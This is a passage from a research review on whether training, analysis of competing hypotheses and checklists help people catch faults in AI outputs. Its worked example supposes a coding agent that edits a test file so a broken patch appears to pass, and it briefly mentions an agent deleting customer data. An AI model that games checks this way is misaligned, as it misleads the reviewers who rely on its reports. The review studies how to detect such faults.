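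Neither trial shows what the training achieved, because everyone in both had received it. The trial with planted errors makes it likely that physicians remain vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training, but untrained physicians might have done much worse. The paper on the trial without planted errors ends with a call for AI education, but the trial shows only the benefit of access to a model. Other measures can still help after training, since 72 AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher with warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

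### Randomising the training itself

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested the effect of brief training on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The trained group spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The control group read only a general introduction. Each pupil then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematical puzzles and decided whether to use them. Half of the answers were wrong.

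| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right decisions overall | about 57% | about 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′), from group averages | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

The small rise in rejected wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. The text seems to have made the pupils more willing to reject answers without making them better at telling which were wrong. The apparent fall in their sensitivity may not be real, given how few pupils there were. Puppart and Aru had excluded five pupils who read the training text in under 30 seconds, which, if anything, should have made the training look better.

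A text this short is a weak test of training, and results from such texts vary. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

A longer workshop with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 two hours of instruction. In small groups, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve science problems on topics the workshop had not covered. Some of the researchers' suggested prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

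Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as untrained pupils (74.4% compared with 79.2%). When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. They also distinguished better between answers to good and poor prompts when judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This looks more like a gain in sensitivity than the Estonian result does, and the new topics make it a modest test of transfer.

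But Clerc and colleagues did not assign pupils to the workshop at random. Which classes took it depended on the school timetable, and 27 pupils who took it were absent for the test. Of the 116 pupils in the analysis, only 40 were untrained. The result is promising, but a difference between the classes could explain part of it.

Training can also improve the way people question an AI without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items by their usefulness in a survival situation, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and then revised it. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and people who started with more wrong items got advice that contained more wrong items. Everyone watched a video about this tendency. One randomly chosen group then learned ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions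 out of the prompt and asking for criticism, while the other group learned general tips for writing prompts.

When people had received the special training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a wrong item at the same place in the ranking. But it repeated wrong items just as often overall, and the trained group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Since both groups had heard about the problem, the trial measures only the effect of the extra strategies.

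Many courses rely on participants' own reports of what they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a randomised trial with 274 people, those who played a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs. Trust in AI fell in both groups. Ratings like these are a poor guide to how someone will review an output. In the French school, pupils' descriptions of their attitudes and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

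A more specific approach is to teach people which tasks a model gets wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why earlier attempts had not fully succeeded. They found that models do have failure patterns worth teaching, but that automatic methods for finding them gave mixed results. They propose testing whether people can use a pattern to predict where the model will fail, which is closer to a reviewer's job than counting how often people accept the model's answers. The lessons would also need updating, because a new model may have different weaknesses.

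Everyday use of AI does not necessarily make up for gaps in training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed true and false claims with an AI over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with the AI's help, but their accuracy on new claims without it declined each week. A reviewer who always has an automated checker may similarly get little practice at finding errors alone.

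### When to retrain

Some training courses work for months and carry over to new problems. The evidence is best for courses in which people practise or learn a definite rule. But no experiment has followed trained reviewers through months of real work with AI, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on decisions with AI last a single session. The lack of longer experiments also limits the case for structuring the review, since a pop-up question that helps on the first day may annoy people by the hundredth, and they may click past it.

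The only refresher schedule with direct experimental support is a second practice session one to two weeks after the first, and that support is mainly for confirmation bias. None of these experiments tested a refresher after three, six or twelve months. The Spanish result gives some reason to retrain within six months, but it covers only two points in time. The effect could have declined steadily, in which case little would remain after another year, or it could have dropped early and then levelled off. These data don't support an annual course over any other interval.

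A company could instead retrain reviewers when they become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, which it could measure by regularly hiding known examples of both in their normal workload. It would need many examples. If a reviewer misses 40% of faults, a test with 50 planted faults has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to reveal a modest decline. Pooling 20 similar reviewers with 50 planted faults each would cut the margin to about 3 points. The company could then tell when the team needed retraining, but not which reviewers had forgotten the most.

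## Whether analysis of competing hypotheses improves accuracy

The second dispute is whether written procedures make people's verdicts more accurate. The best-tested procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer, who devised it, seems to have thought the question settled, since he calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

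### The eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, set out the version that a group of British analysts learned:

1. List every possible explanation, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Going along each row, mark the evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or as irrelevant. Use a double mark for especially compelling evidence.
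4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations, and consider whether to add or combine any explanations.
5. Count the inconsistent marks against each explanation. The one with the fewest is the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong or open to another reading.
7. Report the conclusion, the most useful evidence and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.
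8. List future events or information that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The fifth step is unusual because it counts only the negative ratings. Written as numbers, the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Suppose one explanation has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and another has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second ranks higher, although almost no evidence supports it.

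The rule follows the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to refute theories rather than confirm them. Critics reply that Popper was concerned with universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few single facts could refute the claim that a country is building a nuclear weapon. Some claims about code can be refuted by a single fact, since a patch has not fixed a bug if even one input still triggers it. But much of the evidence a reviewer sees only makes a claim more or less likely.

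### A worked example

Suppose a program crashes about half the time when opened. A coding agent writes a patch and reports that all tests pass. The reviewer considers three explanations: the fix is correct, the bug remains and the agent altered a test to make it pass, or the bug remains and no test checks for it. The reviewer then finds that the agent edited a test file, that the patch changes the line named in the error log, and that the program opens normally on one trial run.

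Each cell in the table gives an ACH rating and, in brackets, an invented probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true. The first row gives invented probabilities for the three explanations before the reviewer looks at any evidence.

| | Correct fix | Altered tests | Tests miss the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| All tests pass | +2 (100%) | +2 (100%) | +2 (100%) |
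| Agent edited a test file | −1 (30%) | +2 (100%) | −1 (30%) |
| Patch changes the line in the error log | +2 (90%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| One trial run without a crash | +2 (100%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| **ACH score** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Chance by Bayes' rule** | 88% | 5% | 7% |

To apply Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies each starting chance by the probabilities below it. For the correct fix, this gives 0.75 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.2025. The results for the other two explanations are 0.0125 and 0.015. The three add up to 0.23, so the chance that the fix is correct is 0.2025/0.23, or 88%. The multiplication assumes the clues are independent of each other under each explanation.

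ACH therefore favours altered tests, the least likely explanation by Bayes' rule, for two reasons. ACH does not include the starting chances, so the rarity of altered tests has no effect on the score. The last two clues also add nothing to the score, because they support the correct fix without contradicting the alternatives. Either reason alone would be enough to change the answer. Even if all three explanations had started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would have put the correct fix slightly ahead of altered tests, at 45% to 42%.

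The ACH result can also depend on how the reviewer divides up the evidence, and Karvetski and Mandel point out that the technique includes no guidance on this. Suppose the reviewer opens the program five times without a crash, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the bug remained. If the reviewer enters each run as a separate row, each row is neutral for the two faulty explanations, and the scores stay the same. If the reviewer enters "five runs without a crash" as one row, it is highly inconsistent with both of them, and the correct fix scores best.

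Reviewers who agree about the evidence can still reach opposite rankings. Suppose five clues count weakly against explanation A and three count more strongly against explanation B. At −1 per clue, A scores −5. A reviewer who readily uses the −2 rating will give B −6 and prefer A, while one who rarely uses it will give B −3 and prefer B.

The table does clearly help in one way, by showing the reviewer what to check. The edited test file is the only evidence against the fix being correct, so the reviewer should open that file and see what the agent changed.

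### Fifty British analysts

In the most informative experiment on ACH, 50 British intelligence analysts worked on a problem with an answer that the researchers could calculate. The analysts had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use the method's eight steps. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

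The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a fictional region's population. The analysts knew which of 12 characteristics the man had, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives chances of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% respectively, so he was most likely a Conda.

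The answer depends on the tribes' sizes. Without them, the same calculation puts the Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%. A technique that leaves out base rates is therefore at a disadvantage on this problem.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
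| Analysts who chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Analysts who used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The average error (mean absolute error) is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. ACH also made no clear difference to how analysts ranked the explanations, which some supporters say is its purpose, rather than estimating probabilities.

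Neither group did well. An analyst who gave every tribe a 25% chance would have had an average error of only 13.5 points. Most of the analysts apparently gained little from the 12 clues, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

ACH users were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but this didn't make them more accurate. Analysts without ACH who rated the evidence well also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship in the ACH group. The researchers suggest that working along the rows of the matrix draws attention to the value of each piece of evidence, but that the scoring rule then combines the evidence badly. They had not predicted this result and think others should try to replicate it.

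### Correcting the estimates afterwards

The same experiment also tested statistical adjustments to the analysts' finished estimates. Adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the groups, because much of the ACH users' extra error came from totals that were too high. A simpler adjustment, dividing each probability by the total, worked slightly better on this problem, with an average error of 13 points.

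Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just three analysts' estimates. Giving more weight to analysts whose original estimates were more coherent did not help.

The researchers caution against calling this the wisdom of crowds. Averaging random numbers instead of analysts' estimates reduced the error by a similar amount, so most of the gain came from reduced variance. Random numbers average about 25% for each tribe, which on this problem is closer to the truth than most analysts' estimates were. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some real knowledge to combine.

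The analysts lost accuracy by neglecting the tribes' sizes. Someone who ignored all 12 characteristics and answered with the population shares would have had an average error of 9.5 points, about the same as the adjusted average of all 50 analysts. But that person would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely.

### How the analysts used the technique

Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written work and found that only five of the 25 in the ACH group had followed ACH's central rule, which is to judge explanations by inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen counted evidence for and against each explanation, which is arguably more sensible. In the other group, 14 of the 25 analysts drew a table like the one in ACH without anyone telling them to.

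The experiment therefore compares people who had learned ACH with people who hadn't, rather than strict use of ACH with unstructured thinking. This is the relevant comparison for a company considering a course, because its reviewers would probably improvise too. It is less informative about software that enforces the steps and calculates the scores.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make the analysts' reasoning more consistent. Only one of the 25 analysts in the ACH group applied a scoring rule in the same way to all the evidence. Dhami and colleagues could check the scoring of nine analysts in the other group, and four of them applied a rule consistently. Nine of the ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their table. In the other group, the reasoning of 16 analysts was clear enough to check, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched it.

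ACH also produced many ties, with 20 of its 25 users ranking at least two tribes equally, compared with three of 16 in the other group. Whole-number ratings are too coarse to separate explanations that differ only moderately.

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, but these analysts showed little sign of it. Dhami and colleagues could classify the methods of 20 analysts in the group without ACH, and only four of them relied on supporting evidence alone. ACH can do little to reduce confirmation bias if most people already consider evidence on both sides.

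### Experiments on confirmation bias

Three other experiments tested whether ACH reduces bias. This is a different question from whether it improves accuracy, since people can weigh evidence fairly and still reach the wrong answer.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the strongest result in favour of ACH. Later research usually cites the experiment as Lehner and colleagues (2008). Twenty-four employees of a research company judged what caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They considered three explanations and received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The ACH group rated each piece as it arrived, while the others rated everything at the end. After each batch, participants divided 100 points among the explanations to show how likely they thought each one was.

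The researchers then measured how closely people's confidence in an explanation predicted their ratings of the next batch of evidence for it. A high correlation suggests people were interpreting new evidence in favour of what they already believed. Among participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

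The benefit for inexperienced people is large, but it comes from comparing only seven people who used ACH with five who didn't. The significance test also treated nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. ACH did not make people more willing to give up the explanation they first favoured. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy, because investigators have never established what caused the explosion. Cheikes and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Folker (1999), in which ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

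A British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence agencies. Seven intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London worked on a scenario that drew on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. But with only 46 participants, the experiment was more likely to miss a medium-sized benefit than to detect it.

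*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with 191 law students. Some learned about ACH and the others received general information about bias. They read about a criminal case with a main suspect and chose six questions to ask from a set of 24, half of which could produce evidence of guilt and half evidence of innocence. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to answers that pointed to innocence.

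Again, there was little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. The other group had also learned about bias, so the experiment can't show whether ACH is better than no preparation. Many students in the ACH group did not apply the method properly, and only about a third reported using the table.

The ACH table may not have the best layout. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same information in different forms. People who saw the explanations as rows and the evidence as columns were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. The ACH layout, with explanations as columns, had no such benefit, and neither did plain text. This may be because people find it easier to read across all the evidence for one explanation before moving to the next. In a second study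 by the same team, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show confirmation bias.

### Less artificial evidence

Intelligence analysts rarely receive a table of exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence. Their 227 participants, all Canadians with university degrees, played analysts at a law enforcement agency. They judged six cases using a suspect's criminal record, described in words such as "likely", and statements from two informants of varying reliability. Software calculated the scores for the ACH group, so participants could not skip the counting rule.

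These cases had no single correct probability, because people interpret words like "likely" differently. Before the task, each participant assigned numbers to such words, and Karvetski and Mandel compared the participant's verdicts with what those numbers implied. They also checked whether participants gave the same answer to two cases with the same structure, and whether their probabilities added up to 100%. ACH users did no better than the other group on any of these tests.

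ACH users also tended to rate evidence as favouring one side when it favoured neither. Evidence is neutral in this way when, for example, an informant gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. A reviewer might make the same mistake by counting an agent's statement that its fix "may or may not work" in the patch's favour.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because coherent judgements can still be wrong. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy directly in their earlier experiment and found that ACH did not improve people's estimates.

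A critical review concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it could be useful. The review covers the six experiments on the British analysts, the battleship, the Iraq scenario, the law students and the two Canadian groups. It recommends that intelligence agencies stop requiring ACH or training in it. One of the review's two authors helped run three of the experiments, but the other three also showed no reliable benefit.

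### The case for the defence

Several of the experiments were small, and the two with 24 and 46 participants could easily have missed a real effect. Sample size is a weaker objection to the two Canadian experiments and the one with law students, which had 147, 227 and 191 participants, according to a reader's notes on the review on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024). ACH showed no advantage in any of these three experiments.

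Most participants were also novices, and ACH may require enough knowledge to judge what each piece of evidence means. The battleship experiment does not support this idea, since only people without experience in analysis benefited, but it included just 12 experienced analysts.

The most serious objection is that the tribe problem gave participants every explanation, every piece of evidence and the exact probabilities. The researchers reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a harder one. This isn't entirely convincing, because the first two steps of ACH are to think of explanations and evidence, which the task already supplied. Nearly all the analysts listed the four tribes, with or without ACH.

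Unlike participants in these experiments, someone reviewing an AI output isn't given the possible explanations. Nobody tells the reviewer that the agent may have altered a test, and a reviewer who doesn't think of it may never open the test file. The experiments are good evidence against ACH's way of combining evidence, but we can learn little from them about whether listing explanations helps people find one they would have overlooked.

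The annotator on Hypothesis raises another possibility, that analysts show little confirmation bias because Heuer's ideas have influenced the profession for decades. If so, the groups without ACH were already getting some of its benefits. Nobody has tested this, but the law students, who probably had much less contact with Heuer's work, also showed little bias. The annotator also suggests that the rule against counting supportive evidence is there because people often cite evidence for their own theory without noticing that it fits the alternatives equally well. But the fourth step of ACH already removes such evidence, so the rule mainly discards support that helps distinguish between the explanations.

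Defenders of ACH, like those of other structured techniques, also value the record it leaves. Heuer recommends it for controversial issues, when analysts want "an audit trail". However, the record is useful only if it reflects the reasoning behind the verdict, and more than a third of the British analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their table. Heuer also thought ACH could help teams understand their disagreements, but in their 2019 article, Dhami and colleagues found little evidence either way.

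### Parts worth keeping

The best-supported part of ACH is identifying which facts would separate the explanations. The British analysts who used ACH were much better at this, but their probability estimates were no better. A reviewer of AI outputs may avoid that problem. An intelligence analyst might wait months for a decisive report, but a programmer can open a test file or try another input straight away, and so has less need to combine weak clues into a score.

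Writing down several explanations also makes sense, especially when a faulty output can look exactly like a sound one. It takes little effort, so it is worth keeping even though the experiments did not test it properly. If the reviewer draws a table, the explanations should probably go in the rows.

People seem to skip checking how far a conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence unless a procedure includes that step. Only one of the 25 analysts without ACH did so. The check is sensible, but no experiment has shown that it improves verdicts.

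The scoring rule is the least well-supported part of the method. Reviewers who need to rank explanations should count the evidence for and against each one and consider how common each one is. A company could estimate how common they are from its own records, such as how often an agent's earlier patches contained altered tests.

For a suspicious patch, a shortened version might take a few minutes. The reviewer would list ways the tests could pass while the bug remained, then run the check that would best distinguish those explanations from a correct fix. A full table is more likely to be worth the time when the evidence is scattered and several people have to agree on what happened, as in an investigation into why an agent deleted a customer's data.

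## Checklists and focused instructions in code review and medicine

A programmer reading a patch and a doctor reading an ECG both look for faults in something that already exists, and someone can usually find out whether they were right. Checking AI outputs is closer to this work than to intelligence forecasting. Researchers have given both professions checklists that remind them what to look for and set out steps to follow. In code review, at least, most of the benefit may come from the reminder.

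### Asking for a security review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering a website's users. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a database query failed, the program copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

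The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received ordinary instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third got the same instructions and a 22-item checklist adapted from one by the software security foundation OWASP. The fourth got a seven-item version covering only issues relevant to this code, including the two flaws.

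| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security review | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Security review, 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Security review, 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that people given security instructions were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this is a ratio of odds. In the group without security instructions, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found none. In the three groups with them, 84 people found at least one and 33 found none. The share of people who found a flaw therefore tripled, from 24% to 72%, which is still a very large effect for a few sentences of instruction.

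The researchers attribute it to "mental attitude", meaning that many developers could spot a security flaw but don't look for one because they regard security as someone else's job or are thinking about other things. Participants' own explanations fit this account. In the ordinary group, the most common reason for missing the logged password was attention to other matters, such as the structure of the code. This reason came up nine times, compared with once in the group that had security instructions but no checklist. Lack of knowledge came up four times in each group, so the instructions seem to have redirected people's attention without making up for what they didn't know. But participants gave these reasons after learning what they had missed, and they may have found it more comfortable to say they weren't looking for the flaw than to say they didn't see it.

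An earlier experiment on writing code, which Braz and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Twelve of the 20 students whose instructions asked for a secure solution stored passwords securely to some degree, compared with none of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security.

The evidence that checklists add nothing is weaker. The short list raised detection of the MD5 flaw by 7 percentage points over instructions alone, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from 13 points worse to 28 points better. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. Others used it but lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One person who missed the flaw had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

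The evidence for instructions has two gaps. The experiment measured only whether people found the planted flaws, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from people getting better at spotting flaws and how much from their becoming more willing to report anything as a flaw. The researchers had also removed other faults from the code, so the experiment could not show whether focusing on security makes reviewers miss other kinds of fault. A reviewer looking for security flaws in an AI-written patch might pay less attention to whether it fixes the bug. A company with two reviewers could ask each to look for a different kind of fault, but then only one person would be looking for each kind.

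### Checklists for ordinary bugs

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance*, tested checklists for finding bugs that make a program do the wrong thing. They hired 70 developers from an Indian outsourcing company, most with little reviewing experience, and analysed results from 67. One group worked without guidance and another had an 18-item checklist. A third used software that presented the same checklist one section of code at a time, highlighting the section and showing only the questions that applied to it.

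A reviewer has to remember what the code is meant to do, how its parts connect and what could be wrong with it, and this can be more than working memory can hold. In theory, both lists reduce this mental workload, and the guided version reduces it more. The table shows the average share of bugs that each group found.

| Code under review | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
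| Small change (3 bugs) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A (9 bugs) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B (10 bugs, most complex) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of bugs they found, so the apparent advantages of the guided list on simple code and the ordinary list on the most complex code may be due to chance. More than half of the reviews in every group found no bugs, which leaves little to compare. In a separate analysis of the small change, the guided list had a statistically significant advantage, but it disappeared after adjustment for stress, reviewing time and workload. Only 15 people used the guided list, and they took 82 minutes on average, compared with 51 for people without guidance.

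The ordinary checklist made the most complex change feel less demanding, with an average workload rating of 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 without guidance. But on the small change, reviewers who reported a higher workload found more bugs. The questionnaire asked about effort as well as difficulty, so a high score may partly reflect greater effort. If so, making a review feel easier is a doubtful goal, since reviewers may try less hard.

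Older experiments on formal code inspection, which Braz and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. In one, students with checklists found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without them. Several others found no significant difference.

Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, studied 622 reviews that beginners at a Munich university wrote of each other's programming homework. For each assignment, students were randomly given no support, a checklist, a model solution or automated test results. They reviewed both faulty and correct programs, so sensitivity can be separated from the response threshold. The figures below cover the 566 reviews for which automated tests could determine whether the program worked.

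| Support | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7% | about 1.0 |
| Checklist | 45% | 11% | about 1.1 |
| Model solution | 30% | 11% | about 0.7 |
| Automated results | 38% | 2% | about 1.7 |

Strickroth found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the four kinds of support. Students with checklists caught more faulty programs than students without support, but they also rejected more sound ones, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) was almost the same. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from a lower threshold for calling a program faulty. The comparison is also uneven, because nearly half of the unsupported reviews came from the first assignment, which had no checklist reviews. The high d′ for automated results depends on a single false alarm.

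Students rejected only 40% of the faulty programs even in the assignment where they could see the results of the same tests that Strickroth used to decide whether a program worked. They may have misread the results or decided that the programs were good enough, and a checklist won't help much with either problem.

Students judged programs much more accurately in reviews where they downloaded the program, which allowed them to run it. In those 35 reviews, they rejected 71% of faulty programs and accepted every sound one. In the other reviews, they rejected 32% of faulty programs and accepted 92% of sound ones. Students chose whether to download, so much of the difference may be because more able or careful students were more likely to do so.

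### Lists of biases and lists of diagnoses

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes two kinds of checklist for doctors. Process checklists guide the doctor's thinking with general prompts such as "what else can it be?", and many are meant to counter bias. Content checklists provide information relevant to the case, and might list the possible causes of a symptom or the features to examine on a heart trace. The distinction reflects a dispute about whether doctors misdiagnose patients mainly because they reason badly or because they don't know enough.

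Bias checklists have a poor record. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave medical professionals written cases designed to lead them into error. Some used a tool called SLOW, which prompted them to consider whether they were sure and why, what was missing from the data, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. According to AHRQ, the tool had no effect on accuracy.

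*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of checklist for reading heart traces. Neither reduced errors overall, though both may help novices. The debiasing checklist did not reduce errors even on cases the researchers had designed to trigger bias. The experiment was small, with 40 first-year trainees and 21 experienced cardiology trainees.

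*Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) reports a partial exception. Chew and colleagues taught final-year medical students a memory aid meant to reduce errors in thinking, and tested them two weeks later. The students beat an untrained group in the first half of the test but not in the second. Chew and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of using the aid offset its benefit. They did not assign students to the groups at random, so the early advantage may not have come from the aid.

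Content-specific checklists do better, though not reliably. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* summarises the main experiments. Cardiology trainees reading heart traces made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. Medical students detected 50.1% of abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 41.9% without. But a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to primary care physicians in real clinics.

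Systematic reviews offer little more certainty. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* found four checklist studies and reports improved accuracy in two Canadian studies of heart problems, but no difference from usual care in a study of a symptom list. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of tools and teaching meant to reduce bias and found mixed results. None of the studies examined decisions in a clinical setting or followed people long term.

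### When the right answer is missing from the list

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why content lists are unreliable. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, choosing from 30 medical tests. One group only gave a diagnosis. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest did this too, but with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in only three of their six cases. These students knew that it might be missing.

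| Condition | Correct diagnosis | Average confidence (out of 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

A list that contained the answer raised accuracy from 49% to 75%. The fall from 49% to 43% with an incomplete list could easily be due to chance. If we take both figures at face value, a list improves accuracy on average when it contains the answer more than about 19% of the time, since (49 − 43)/(75 − 43) is about 0.19. Most sensible lists of faults in AI outputs would probably contain the answer that often.

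Average results can hide a serious weakness in checklists. If every reviewer in a company uses the same list, all of them may miss the same unlisted faults. The problem is worse if the list also makes them more confident. Kämmer and colleagues found that a list raised confidence by about 10 points whether or not it contained the correct diagnosis, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and whether the answer was right.

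Requiring students to write down alternative diagnoses did not significantly improve their accuracy. They listed about four diagnoses per case, and the correct one was among them 69% of the time, but they chose it only 53% of the time. These results also bear on the first step of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), listing the possible hypotheses, which earlier experiments left largely untested.

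### When a list spoils a correct answer

Any prompt to reconsider can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. Whether it fixes more errors than it causes depends on how often people are right to begin with. Reviewer A, from the earlier example, misses 20 of 50 faulty outputs and correctly accepts 855 of 950 sound ones. Suppose A goes through a checklist before accepting any output. If the checklist corrects a fifth of the misses, A catches four more faulty outputs. If it also leads A to reverse only 2% of the correct acceptances, A rejects 17 more sound ones.

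Medical evidence suggests that checklists can reduce accuracy. AHRQ describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013), who compared medical students' immediate diagnoses with their diagnoses after using a checklist. The checklists reduced accuracy on easy cases. A list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases, but a general checklist about bias didn't help on either kind. People usually get easy cases right at first, so a checklist gives them few errors to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

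Difficulty is only a rough guide to whether someone's first answer was right, since students get some easy cases wrong and some difficult ones right. A proper test would record each person's answer before and after using the list, and count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The experiment by Kämmer and colleagues compared different groups of students, so it can't provide this count. But a list containing the correct diagnosis helped with easy cases as well as difficult ones, so lists don't always do harm on easy ones.

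Researchers will tend to overrate checklists if they test them only on difficult or faulty examples. Most outputs are sound in many kinds of review, so a trial should include a realistic share of sound outputs.

### Conditions for a useful list

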